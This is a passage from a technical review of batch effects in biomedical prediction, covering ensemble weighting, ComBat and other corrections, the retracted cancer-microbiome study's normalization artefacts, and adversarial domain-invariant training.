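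Confounding between study and disease cannot explain most of the ensemble's advantage, because the ensemble with sample-size weights won most often where the two training studies had nearly the same share of active disease. Confounding was present in the African and Indian data combined, where study alone would predict active disease with an AUC of 0.73, so a merged classifier could have used it as a shortcut unless ComBat removed it. Most of the advantage may instead come from the difference between sequencing and microarray data, which ComBat may not have fully removed.

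In the published version, Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2021) also conclude that merging is better when batches differ little and that the ensemble is more robust when they differ severely. The percentages don't show how large the gains were, though, and resampling patients from the same three studies can't show how the methods would compare in a fourth study.

The experiment also did not include an ensemble trained on batch-corrected data. Gao and Sun tested ComBat with both approaches in *Batch normalization followed by merging is powerful for phenotype prediction* (2023), using six tuberculosis studies and six gut microbiome studies of colorectal cancer. ComBat improved the predictions of both approaches, and both then performed well, so an ensemble does not seem to be a substitute for batch correction. In their simulations, each approach beat the other in some scenarios. Their version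 of ComBat adjusts the training studies to match the test study, so it needs profiles from a group of new patients before the classifier can score any of them.

Gao and Sun also tried having each classifier rank the new patients, then averaging the ranks instead of the scores. This could help when classifiers order patients correctly but score them on different scales, as they might after training on studies with 13% and 57% active disease. Averaging ranks performed about as well as weighting the scores.

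### Weighting single trees

A random forest is an ensemble of trees, so researchers can weight each tree separately instead of giving the whole forest one weight. In *Tree-Weighting for Multi-Study Ensemble Learners*, Ramchandran, Patil and Parmigiani (2020) trained a forest on each study, pooled the trees from all the forests, and used stacking to weight each one. A tree that relies on something peculiar to its study can then get a small weight even if the rest of its forest transfers well to other studies.

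One comparison used gene-expression profiles from 15 ovarian cancer studies, ten for training and five for testing, with outcomes simulated from ten genes. Weighted trees predicted best, followed by weighted forests and then a single forest trained on the merged data. An ensemble that gave every forest the same weight did worse than merging, so the benefit came from the weighting rather than from keeping the studies separate.

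Some of the advantage over merging may have had nothing to do with differences between studies. Weighted trees and weighted forests also beat merging when the researchers split a single study at random into five parts and gave every part the same relation between genes and outcome. This may be because the stacking weights didn't have to add up to 1. In the main simulations, the weights of 100 trees averaged 0.026, for a total of 2.6, so stacking also stretched the predictions away from the average. Forests often predict values too close to the average, and stretching would correct that, but the merged forest had no such correction. Stretching reduces squared error, which the researchers measured, but it doesn't change the order of the patients, so it wouldn't improve an AUC.

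In real breast cancer data, even the unweighted ensemble beat merging. The researchers predicted survival in five studies with 336 patients in total, training on four and testing on the fifth. The merged forest's log loss, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes, was several orders of magnitude higher than any ensemble's. A few confident mistakes could produce such a gap, so the merged forest didn't necessarily rank patients much worse. The second task was to predict one gene's activity from the others in six studies. All three ensembles again beat merging, and weighted trees did slightly better than weighted forests.

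### Boosting, and a rule that is hard to apply

*Multi-Study Boosting* (Shyr, Sur and colleagues, 2022) extended the threshold theorem to boosting, the method behind XGBoost, but with linear models in place of decision trees. In simulations with four training studies of 100 patients each, merging predicted better at low heterogeneity and the ensemble predicted better at high heterogeneity, with the crossover at the level given by the theorem. The crossover occurred at lower heterogeneity for a version of boosting that changes the weight of only one feature at each step.

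In their breast cancer example, they predicted tumour size from 40 genes, training on five studies with 643 patients. The theorem requires knowing which genes' effects vary between studies. Nobody knows this, so they chose eight genes at random. They report a heterogeneity of 0.0432, which is above the interval of 0.020 to 0.026, so by the theorem the ensemble should predict better. Yet they describe the estimate as below the interval and recommend merging, which did predict better for boosting with ridge regression. Either one of the printed numbers is wrong or the rule failed in this case.

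The learning algorithm also affected the result. On the same data, ensembling did better than merging for boosted trees, and the two were about equal for boosting one feature at a time. A developer could avoid estimating heterogeneity by comparing merging and ensembling in the inner loop of leave-one-study-out validation. The ensemble weights then have to come from the training studies alone. With three studies in total, only two are left for setting the weights, and stacking had problems with that number in the tuberculosis data.

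### Studies with one class or few cases

A classifier needs both cases and controls to train on, so an ensemble of single-study models has to leave out studies without controls, such as two of the colorectal cancer cohorts.

A pooled model can include studies that contain only one class, but these studies make batch signatures more predictive of class. Suppose two studies each have 50 cases and 50 controls, and a third has 100 cases and no controls. In the pooled data, a classifier that only recognises the third study's batch signature detects half of all cases with no false positives.

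Sample-size weights give too much weight to studies with very unequal numbers of cases and controls. In the American nurses' cohort, which had 14 cases of colorectal cancer and 448 controls, the estimated difference between cases and controls is about as precise as in a study with 27 of each, yet sample-size weights would count the cohort as 462 samples. Weighting by 1/(1/*m* + 1/*n*), where *m* and *n* are the numbers of cases and controls, would be more sensible.

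Small studies also make cross-study weights unreliable. In the example with studies A, B and C, suppose half the samples in each study are cases. The average AUC of A's classifier comes from the two small studies, so its standard error is about 0.05. B's classifier can be tested on the large study, so the standard error of its average AUC is about 0.04. If chance lowered A's AUC from 0.75 to 0.70 and raised B's from 0.70 to 0.74, their weights would change from 0.50 and 0.40 to 0.41 and 0.49, giving B's classifier, trained on 50 samples, more weight than A's, trained on 900.

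Equal and sample-size weights avoid this error because they don't depend on measured performance. A compromise is to estimate the weights but penalise extreme ones. Ramchandran and colleagues got the most robust results from a ridge penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero. They reason that a classifier that does poorly on the other training studies may still be useful in a new study that differs from all of them.

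### A bias that every study shares

No choice of weights removes an error that all the studies have in common. Suppose each study's estimate of an effect is μ + *b* + γₖ, where μ is the true effect, *b* is the shared bias and γₖ is the study's own departure. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average is

μ + *b* + Σ *w*ₖγₖ

Adding studies shrinks the last term, but *b* stays the same size. Merging leaves it in place too.

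Blood tests for cancer could easily have such a bias. If the controls' tubes wait longer than the patients' in every study, classifiers that rely on waiting time will transfer well between studies, and cross-study weights and stacking will favour them.

A study that collected blood from patients and controls in the same clinic would expose the problem, but not if it were one of ten training studies. The classifier trained on it would probably do worse on the other nine and so get a small weight. A developer who has one such study should therefore use it only as the test set.

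## Correcting batch differences before training

Batch correction changes the measurements so that the studies look alike and one classifier can train on all of them, whereas ensembles train on each study separately. Correction helped in the tuberculosis data, but in simulations by Soneson and colleagues, cross-validation remained badly biased after correction when batch and label were heavily confounded.

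### A shift and a scale for each gene

ComBat assumes that a batch changes a gene's readings in two ways: it adds a constant, and it stretches or squeezes their spread. The reading *x* of one gene in a sample from batch *b* is then

*x* = α + β*y* + γ_b + δ_b ε

where *y* is the label (1 for a case, 0 for a control), α is the gene's baseline, β is the difference between cases and controls, γ_b is the batch's shift, δ_b is its scale, and ε is the remaining variation. Statisticians call this a location-and-scale model. ComBat estimates these quantities and computes the corrected reading

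*x*\* = α + β*y* + (*x* − α − β*y* − γ_b)/δ_b

Suppose the baseline is 7, and a batch has a shift of 1 and a scale of 2. A control's reading of 10 becomes 7 + (10 − 7 − 1)/2 = 8 after correction.

Estimates of γ_b and δ_b are noisy in small batches, so ComBat pulls each gene's estimates towards the values typical of all genes in that batch. Users can leave out the β*y* term so that the correction ignores the labels. Mean-centring is simpler and only subtracts each gene's average within a batch from that gene's values.

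### Correcting a new patient

The formula needs the label, which is unknown for a new patient. It also needs other samples from the same batch. A single patient from a new hospital is a batch of one, so subtracting the batch average gives zero for every gene, and all such patients would look identical.

Hornung, Causeur and colleagues (2016), in *Improving cross-study prediction through addon batch effect adjustment and addon normalization*, add a third requirement, which is that correcting new samples must not change the training data. Otherwise the classifier would change every time a new batch arrived. Their "add-on" adjustment works like this:

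1. Estimate whatever doesn't depend on the batch, such as each gene's baseline, from the training data, and save it.
2. When a new batch arrives, estimate its shift and scale without using labels.
3. Adjust only the new samples, and score them with the unchanged classifier.

Add-on ComBat leaves the training data unchanged, so it can be used with an existing classifier. It requires the original training data and a reasonably large group of new patients.

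Quantile normalization has an add-on version that works for one patient at a time. It saves the average lowest reading in the training samples, the average second-lowest, and so on, then replaces each of the new patient's readings with the saved average of the same rank. If the saved averages for three genes are 2, 5 and 9, a patient with readings of 4, 12 and 7 gets 2, 9 and 5.

### Frozen surrogate variable analysis

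Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2014), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, designed a correction for single patients that needs neither the label nor the batch of the new sample. They write the table of readings as

*X* = *BS* + Γ*G* + *U*

where *S* holds the labels and *B* their effects on each gene, *G* holds hidden factors such as batch and Γ their effects, and *U* is independent measurement error. The labels of the training samples are known, and the software estimates the rest:

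1. For each gene, it estimates the probability that hidden factors affect the gene but the label does not.
2. It weights the genes by these probabilities and extracts the main patterns they share. These patterns, called surrogate variables, stand in for *G*. The software alternates between steps 1 and 2.
3. It estimates Γ by regression and subtracts Γ*G* from the training data. The classifier trains on what is left.
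4. It adds one new sample to the training table and extracts the patterns again with the saved weights, which gives the new sample's values of *G*.
5. It multiplies these values by the saved Γ, subtracts the result from the new sample, and passes the sample to the classifier.

The weights and Γ are the "frozen" parts. New samples go in one at a time because a group of similar ones could dominate the patterns.

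In simulations, frozen SVA generally improved accuracy when batch and label were correlated. The benefit shrank once the correlation passed 0.85, because the method could no longer separate batch from label. (The correlation in a 90/10 dataset is 0.8.) On real data, Parker and colleagues split each of nine microarray studies at random into a training half and a test half. Accuracy rose significantly in five studies, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and did not change significantly in the other four. Because the splits were random, this experiment doesn't test how well the method works in a new study.

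### Predicting sex in 34 datasets

Hornung and colleagues tested classifiers across studies, using 34 datasets from one type of microarray. They trained classifiers on each dataset in turn to predict a person's sex from gene expression, then tested them on the other 33. Such a classifier isn't needed in practice, but sex has a strong and clearly defined signal in every dataset. The classifiers made almost no errors in cross-validation within a dataset, but many more when tested on other datasets.

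They compared seven kinds of correction with seven versions of common classifiers:

- **ComBat, mean-centring and two ratio methods** performed about equally well, and improved most classifiers.
- **Frozen SVA** never improved performance and often reduced it. The same was true of FAbatch, a method that Hornung and two of the other researchers had developed themselves.
- **Add-on quantile normalization** often helped and never did harm, so they recommend it when patients arrive one at a time.

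Corrections that rely on a group of new samples often made predictions slightly worse when the group had only five people. They also didn't help boosting, which was nearly perfect without them. The boosting result may be specific to predicting sex, since boosting can rely on a few genes on the sex chromosomes that differ enormously between men and women.

Because each classifier trained on a single dataset, the experiment shows that correction can repair shifted measurements, but not that it prevents shortcuts.

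The results for frozen SVA are a reason to be cautious about classifiers that use it, such as *CanID*, which diagnoses childhood cancers from RNA and applies the correction to each new sample. Comparing CanID's accuracy in outside cohorts with and without the correction would show whether it helps.

In simulated gut microbiome data, Gao and Sun found that ComBat markedly raised the lasso's AUC in new studies but only slightly raised a support vector machine's. *Comparison of the effectiveness of different normalization methods for metagenomic cross-study phenotype* also used simulated gut data and found that shifting the batch averages lowered the AUC from about 0.7 to about 0.5 when simple scaling methods were used to normalize the data. Batch correction kept the AUC near 0.7, as long as the batches had the same variance.

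### How centring shrinks a real difference

Suppose a gene is exactly 1 unit higher in cases than in controls, and the two batches of the 90/10 dataset have no technical difference at all. The gene's average is then 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, purely because of who is in each batch. Mean-centring subtracts these averages:

| | Batch A | Batch B | Average over both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 0.1 (90 people) | 0.9 (10 people) | 0.18 |
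| Controls | −0.9 (10 people) | −0.1 (90 people) | −0.18 |

If a share *q* of the cases is in one batch and the same share of the controls is in the other, centring multiplies the true difference between cases and controls by 4*q*(1 − *q*). This factor is 1 when *q* is 50%, 0.84 at 70%, 0.36 at 90% and 0 at 100%.

Centring loses less information than this suggests, because it also shrinks chance differences. If the gene has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the true difference is 7.1 standard errors before centring and 4.2 after. But a developer who keeps only genes with a difference of at least 0.5 would drop this one after centring.

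Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, describe this deflation of group differences as the usual result when groups are spread unevenly across batches. It could explain why, in *Microarray Normalization Revisited for Reproducible Breast Cancer Biomarkers*, applying ComBat across 38 studies raised the share of tumours with a misclassified hormone-receptor status from 10.3% to 18.2%. That paper attributes the increase to the data containing only patients, because ComBat is meant for data with two groups, such as patients and controls. But if the studies had different shares of receptor-positive tumours, ComBat would have removed part of the receptor signal along with the batch differences.

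As with DEBIAS-M, errors can occur when new patients include a different share of cases from the training data. Suppose a feature averages 1 in cases and 0 in controls, and 90% of the training samples are cases. The training average is then 0.9, which is 0.4 above the midpoint between cases and controls. In a new study with equal numbers of each, controls are 0.5 below the study's average, so centring puts them only 0.1 below the midpoint instead of 0.5. Many controls will then look like cases. Hornung and colleagues saw this after ComBat, when random forests trained on their five most unbalanced datasets assigned almost every new sample to the class that was more common in training.

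Measuring the same reference material in every batch helps separate batch shifts from differences between patients. If a reference sample measures 5.0 in the training laboratory and 5.6 in the new one, the shift is 0.6 regardless of how many new patients are ill. In *Batch adjustment by reference alignment (BARA)*, Gradin, Lindstedt and Johansson (2019) compress the profiles into the main patterns of the training data, then use a few reference samples to correct the shift between batches. They report high and consistent performance on public datasets.

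### Writing the labels into the data

Including the β*y* term in ComBat protects the difference between cases and controls, but it also makes the corrected values depend on the labels. In the first example, a control's reading of 10 became 8. If β is 1, a case from the same batch with the same reading gets 7 + 1 + (10 − 7 − 1 − 1)/2, or 8.5. This gap of 0.5 comes entirely from the labels, and in general it equals β(1 − 1/δ_b).

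If researchers use class labels to correct batch differences across the whole dataset before cross-validation, the corrected test samples contain information about their own labels. A new patient's label is unknown, so the correction can't use it, and the classifier will do worse in practice than in cross-validation.

The labels can mislead even when every batch has the same scale. For a gene unrelated to the disease in the 90/10 dataset, the correction's estimate of β has a chance error of about 0.24, and the corrected data show exactly this estimated difference. An ordinary test on the corrected data assumes an error of only 0.14, so a test meant to flag 5% of unrelated genes will flag about 24%. With 20,000 such genes, it will produce 4,800 false leads instead of 1,000. Nygaard and colleagues warn about this exaggerated confidence.

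*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* contrasts this two-step approach with one-step methods, which include batch in the final statistical model. The model can then account for the larger error when it is used to identify disease genes. One-step methods are less useful for prediction because the model has no estimate of the effect of a hospital that was not in the training data.

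### Cancer types from tumour microbes

A correction can also change samples in ways that reveal their labels, even when it isn't given the labels. This is central to a dispute about *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), by Poore and colleagues. They searched The Cancer Genome Atlas sequencing data for microbial DNA and RNA, and reported distinct microbial signatures in tumours and blood for most major types of cancer. Most of their classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

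Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and identified two errors. The first was that much of the supposedly microbial DNA was human. In 156 bladder cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had counted an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per sample, but the reanalysis found 36.

The second error arose during normalization. Poore and colleagues had used Voom-SNM to take logarithms of the counts and remove technical differences. One feature was *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus detected in only one of the 17,625 samples. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical cancers had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A single cutoff could therefore pick out 90% of these cancers with few false positives, and the virus became the most important feature in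 one classifier for this cancer.

To find out how much such marks could achieve, Gihawi and colleagues ran a simple test:

1. They selected microbes and samples for which every raw count was zero.
2. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values that Poore and colleagues had published for the same samples and microbes. This gave 66 features for 12,803 tumours.
3. They trained a classifier for each of 32 cancer types with the original code.

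The raw data contained no information, so the classifiers should have performed no better than chance. But their median sensitivity was 94% and median specificity was 90%. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, they did at least as well as the original classifiers.

### How a zero acquires a mark

Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact step that went wrong. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the error to two features of the method. First, taking logarithms turns zeros into other numbers. The Voom transformation adds 0.5 to each count and divides by the total number of fragments in millions before taking the logarithm, so a count of zero becomes −1 in a sample with 1 million fragments and −3 in a sample with 4 million.

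Second, the method adjusted for sequencing centre, and the centres had handled different cancers. Adrenocortical cancer and nine other types were sequenced only at the University of North Carolina, so any adjustment to that centre's samples affected a particular set of cancers. The method also adjusted for the hospital of origin, which could be worse because each source site code in the atlas covers only one cancer type.

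Such an adjustment might be small compared with the natural variation between patients in a microbe that is really present. But a microbe with no counts has no natural variation, so even a tiny adjustment can separate the groups perfectly. In head and neck cancer, the normalized values of one absent virus were mostly 3.07584 or 3.07586 in normal tissue and slightly higher in nearly all tumours.

### The defence and the retraction

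The original group replied in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They point out that Voom-SNM never received the cancer types. They also trained separate classifiers on raw and on normalized counts within each sequencing centre. The AUCs were equivalent and the classifiers relied on similar microbes, so the group concludes that normalization did not create the signal. They accept that correcting for centre and hospital could in theory have introduced information about cancer type indirectly, but consider the practical effect minimal.

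This is good evidence that the classifiers didn't need normalization to succeed within a centre. But it can't reveal marks that distinguish one centre from another, and it doesn't explain how classifiers succeeded on features with no counts. The raw counts could also contain their own batch signature, because different cancers came from different source sites even within one centre.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues then repeated the analysis after removing human DNA much more strictly and correcting for centre with a newer method. Their classifier distinguished 24 cancer types from tumour samples with a balanced accuracy of 78.8%, compared with about 4% for guessing. Holding out whole source sites, as Chowdhury and Kamal did for gene expression, would better test whether this signal comes from the tumours.

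*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert reviewers considered both the criticism and the reply and confirmed that the affected conclusions were no longer supported. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* reports that Rob Knight, who led the work, said the retraction was warranted but the major conclusions were true.

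More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025, *Retraction Note*) retracted one that predicted cancer survival and drug response, because they could not reproduce their results when they reanalysed their data with an updated method.

### Reanalyses from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies differ on how much of the signal is real. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and Clark (2025) examined a different collection, from Genomics England, of tumours from 8,908 patients with 22 cancer types. Only colorectal tumours had microbial communities distinct enough to identify them reliably.

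Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, are more positive. They compared two revised sets of microbial profiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, one from each side of the dispute. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancer types, depending on the starting set, a cancer's profile in one set was closer to its own profile in the other set than to the profiles of different cancers. Ma and colleagues conclude that the signatures are biological and not artefacts of processing.

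That conclusion is too strong, because both sets come from the same sequencing data. If a reagent at one centre contaminated the samples of one cancer type, both analyses would detect it and give matching results. The comparison does show that the signatures don't depend on one group's software. The English result seems more informative about biology, since it uses different patients.

Ma and colleagues also checked the profiles against known infections. Both sets detected human papillomavirus well in head and neck cancer, but neither reliably detected *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer or hepatitis B virus in liver cancer. Only one set detected Epstein-Barr virus in stomach tumours.

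Developers can run the all-zero test on other data by training a classifier only on the batch-corrected values of features that were constant before correction. Its AUC should be near 0.5. A higher AUC means the correction has added information about the labels.

### Comparing genes within one sample

Some classifiers avoid the need for correction by comparing measurements from the same sample. The simplest version uses one pair of genes and calls a sample a case if gene 1 is more active than gene 2. To choose the pair, the software computes a score for every possible pair:

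| P(gene 1 > gene 2 among cases) − P(gene 1 > gene 2 among controls) |

If gene 1 is higher in 90% of cases and 20% of controls, the score is 0.7. The developer can use the best pair alone or let several pairs vote.

Suppose the two genes read 8 and 6 in a patient. A laboratory that adds 3 to every reading will get 11 and 9, and one that doubles every reading will get 16 and 12. The first gene is still higher in both cases, so the prediction stays the same. A laboratory can apply the rule to a single sample, without reference data or other patients.

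The protection fails if a batch affects the two genes differently. A kit that raises only gene 2 by 3 would change readings of 8 and 6 to 8 and 9, which reverses the prediction. ComBat tries to remove such gene-specific shifts. Confounding is also still a danger. If most cases came from a hospital whose kit raises gene 1 relative to gene 2, the pair would get a high score for that reason alone. And 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, so in a small study some will score well by chance.

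Using pairs does not solve the problem in practice either. In the 26 lung studies, the pair-based classifier ISSAC lost about as much performance on average in held-out studies as the support vector machine did.

### Optimal transport for cell-free DNA

Optimal transport goes back to comparing samples with each other, but it doesn't assume that a batch effect is just a shift and a scale. It looks for the cheapest way to turn one laboratory's collection of profiles into another's. If *c*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between profile *i* from the first laboratory and profile *j* from the second, the method chooses matching weights *P*(*i*, *j*) that minimise

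Σ *P*(*i*, *j*) *c*(*i*, *j*)

with every profile in a laboratory receiving the same total weight. Suppose three healthy people have readings of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 in one laboratory, and three others have 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8 in the second. Matching them in order shows that the second laboratory reads 0.3 higher. With thousands of measurements, the matches can reveal distortions that differ from one part of the genome to another.

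In *DAGIP*, Passemiers, Tuveri and colleagues (2025) use this approach to correct cell-free DNA data for differences in laboratory preparation and sequencing. They report that it improves the detection of cancer and of gained or lost chromosome regions. The journal *eLife* reviewed an earlier version, *Alleviating cell-free DNA sequencing biases with optimal transport*. The reviewers called the method useful but found the validation partly incomplete, and asked for comparisons with other algorithms on a wider range of data.

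Optimal transport has the same weakness as centring when the two groups contain different shares of cancer patients. If half the people tested at one laboratory have cancer and a tenth of those at the other do, equal weights force the method to match some cancer patients with healthy people, and the correction will remove part of the cancer signal. Fitting the correction on healthy people from both laboratories and applying it to everyone reduces this risk. The healthy groups still need to be similar in age and other characteristics that affect cell-free DNA.

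## Training models to ignore batch

Domain-invariant training changes what the model learns from the data, whereas batch correction adjusts the data before training. The model first turns each profile into a shorter list of numbers, and training penalises it if the batch can be predicted from those numbers. The approach comes from the field of domain adaptation. In *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, Orouji, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that batch correction aims mainly to remove technical variation, while domain adaptation aims to produce a model that works across datasets.

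### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses three neural networks:

1. An encoder turns a profile of, say, 10,000 genes into 100 numbers, called the embedding.
2. A label predictor uses the embedding to predict the disease.
3. A batch predictor, called the adversary, uses the same embedding to predict the batch.

Training adjusts the parameters of the label predictor and the adversary to reduce each one's own errors. It adjusts the encoder's parameters to reduce the label predictor's errors and increase the adversary's. If this works, the adversary does no better than chance, and the embedding is a domain-invariant representation.

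In mathematical terms, the encoder and label predictor minimise

*L*(label) − λ*L*(batch)

while the adversary minimises *L*(batch). Here *L* is a loss, a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes, and λ is a trade-off weight that sets how much hiding the batch matters.

Suppose two batches are equally common. An adversary that guesses has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives the right batch a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.05. One encoder has a label loss of 0.30 and a batch loss of 0.05. A second hides the batch completely but loses some disease signal, so its label loss is 0.40 and its batch loss is 0.69. Training minimises the label loss minus λ times the batch loss. With λ = 1, this total is 0.25 for the first encoder and −0.29 for the second, so training favours the second. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.295 and 0.331, so training favours the first.

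Developers have to choose λ, the weight on the batch penalty, by testing on held-out batches. In random-split cross-validation, models score better when they use a confounded batch signal, so the best-scoring λ would be close to zero.

Gradient reversal lets all three networks train together. Networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal number would affect the loss. Müller and Berens (2026) explain in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* that a gradient reversal layer passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder. The encoder is therefore adjusted in ways that make the batch harder to predict.

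### Alternatives to an adversary

Another approach compares the embeddings of different batches directly. Maximum mean discrepancy uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For batches A and B, it equals

(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If the averages are 0.6 within each batch and 0.2 between them, the discrepancy is 0.8. If the two batches have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the discrepancy is zero. Adding the discrepancy to the loss trains the encoder to make the batches overlap, without requiring a second network.

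A third method uses an autoencoder, which pairs the encoder with a decoder that reconstructs the original profile from the embedding. In scVI, a program for single-cell RNA data, the decoder also receives the batch. It can then reproduce batch effects without getting them from the embedding, so the encoder is less likely to store them, though it still can. *Biologically relevant integration of transcriptomics profiles from cancer cell lines* combines such a decoder with an adversary to integrate data from laboratory-grown cells, human tumours grown in mice and patients' tumours.

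Invariant risk minimisation allows the embedding to reveal the batch, but requires one rule for predicting the label to be the best rule in every batch. It assumes that the causes of a disease relate to it in the same way everywhere, while spurious correlations vary. The method can fail when batch and disease are confounded. For example, if 90% of samples in batch A and 10% in batch B are from people with the disease, and the embedding contains only the batch name, then predicting those percentages is the best available rule in both batches, so the method accepts the shortcut. It can exclude a shortcut only if the shortcut's relation to disease varies between the groups being compared. This would happen if the groups were studies that used the same two sequencing machines, and one machine processed mostly cases in some studies and mostly controls in others.

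### Why full independence forces errors

Removing all batch information can be worse than leaving it in. If the embedding of the 90/10 dataset is independent of batch, any classifier that uses only the embedding must label the same share *r* of samples "case" in both batches.

In batch A, 90% of the samples are cases, so the error is at least 0.9 − *r*. If *r* is 50%, for example, the classifier misses at least 40 of the 90 cases. In batch B, only 10% are cases, so the error is at least *r* − 0.1. The average error over the two batches is therefore at least

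½[(0.9 − *r*) + (*r* − 0.1)] = 0.4

The share *r* cancels, so no classifier, threshold or number of samples can bring the average error below 40%. In general, the minimum is half the difference between the two case shares, so it is 20% when the shares are 70% and 30%, and zero when they are equal.

Independence rules out a perfect disease test because such a test would also identify the batch of 90% of these samples. It also rules out any gene that is higher in cases because, as in the mean-centring example, such a gene averages higher in batch A even without a batch effect.

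In practice, adversarial training rarely makes the embedding fully independent of batch. If the best possible predictor identifies the batch from the embedding for a share *a* of the samples, then by the same argument the average error is at least 0.9 − *a* (for *a* between 50% and 90%). When *a* is 60%, the minimum error is still 30%. It reaches zero only when *a* is 90%, the accuracy with which the perfect disease test predicts batch.

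Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general theorem of this kind. If ε(A) and ε(B) are the errors in the two batches, then

ε(A) + ε(B) ≥ ½(*d*(*Y*) − *d*(*Z*))²

where *d*(*Y*) measures how much the label distributions differ between the batches, and *d*(*Z*) does the same for the embeddings. Both are Jensen-Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The theorem applies when *d*(*Y*) is at least as large as *d*(*Z*). In the 90/10 example, *d*(*Y*) is 0.73, so full invariance gives a minimum average error of 13%. This is weaker than the 40% from the direct argument, and Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest.

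They also trained adversarial networks on three collections of handwritten or photographed digits whose digit frequencies differed. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the training collection kept rising. A developer who watched only the training accuracy would have trained for too long.

When batches have equal shares of cases, the 40% minimum no longer applies, but training can still fail. Zhao and colleagues constructed two batches that a single rule classifies perfectly, then shifted both so that they overlapped exactly. The shift put batch A's cases on top of batch B's controls, so any rule that was right in one batch was wrong in the other. An adversary could not distinguish the batches, because their overall distributions matched.

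### Independence within each class

A better requirement is that cases from A look like cases from B, and controls from A like controls from B. The overall distributions can then differ between batches that contain different shares of cases. A perfect disease test meets this requirement, so the 40% minimum no longer applies.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, proved that the requirement also sets an upper limit on the error. A classifier's average error over two batches can't exceed its error on the class it classifies worse in one of them. If it misses 10% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the controls in batch A, its average error over A and B is at most 10%.

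One way to meet the requirement is to train one adversary on cases and another on controls. This needs labels and enough samples of both classes in every batch. In the 90/10 dataset, the adversary for controls would have only ten samples from A. A study with no controls can't be aligned on controls. Giving a single adversary the classifier's predictions along with the embedding is not enough, because the lower limit on the error still applies, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed.

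A new hospital has no labels, so its share of cases has to be estimated. Suppose a classifier has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate, and calls 26% of the new hospital's patients cases. If *q* is the true share of cases, then

0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.26

which gives *q* = 10%. If half the training samples are cases, each case then gets a weight of 0.2 and each control a weight of 1.8, so that the training data have the same mix as the new hospital. The encoder is then trained to make the weighted training data and the new data look alike.

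Tachet des Combes and colleagues report large improvements over the unweighted methods when the label distributions differ greatly. However, the estimate of *q* assumes that the sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same in the new hospital, and a batch effect could change both. Matching the weighted data guarantees a match within each class only if the classes form separate clusters in the embedding, and early cancers may not form a separate cluster in blood data.

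### An adversary for five breast cancer datasets

Dincer, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *Adversarial deconfounding autoencoder for learning robust gene expression embeddings*, added an adversary to an autoencoder. Their encoder learns without disease labels, so it minimises the squared difference between each profile and its reconstruction, minus λ times the adversary's loss, with λ set to 1. They trained the autoencoder first, then the adversary, and then alternated between the two.

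The main test used 1,139 breast tumours from five microarray datasets. An ordinary autoencoder trained on the two largest stored a lot of batch information, with 78% of the numbers in its embedding significantly correlated with which dataset a tumour came from. For the test, the researchers trained on four datasets and held out the fifth. An elastic net used the embeddings to predict oestrogen-receptor status and tumour grade.

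The alternatives to the adversarial version were a plain autoencoder and autoencoders trained after mean-centring, gene standardization or ComBat. On held-back tumours from the four training datasets, the adversarial version was barely better than these alternatives for receptor status and worse than some of them for grade. On the fifth dataset, it was better than all of them for both tasks. (The paper shows these scores only in charts.) A method that removes a shortcut should produce this pattern of little or no gain inside the training studies and a clear gain outside them.

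The evidence is still thin. The ten repetitions varied the networks' random training but used the same held-out dataset, so they don't show how much the gain would vary between studies. Because every alternative also used an autoencoder, the experiment can't show whether the adversary improves on an elastic net trained directly on the genes, which many developers would otherwise use.

A second test, on 672 brain tumours, used the patient's sex in place of the batch. Classifiers trained on women's embeddings predicted tumour subtype in men, and vice versa, better with the adversary than with the alternatives. The share of each subtype differed between men and women, but the result is still consistent with the lower limit on error. For example, if the shares differed by 10 percentage points, making the embeddings fully independent of sex would force an average error of only 5%.

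Other researchers have extended this design. *Novel multi-omics deconfounding variational autoencoders can obtain meaningful disease subtyping* adapts it to several kinds of molecular data at once and also tests a penalty term in place of the adversary. In *USADAE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply adversarial learning to hidden covariates in RNA data.

### Five mass-spectrometry datasets

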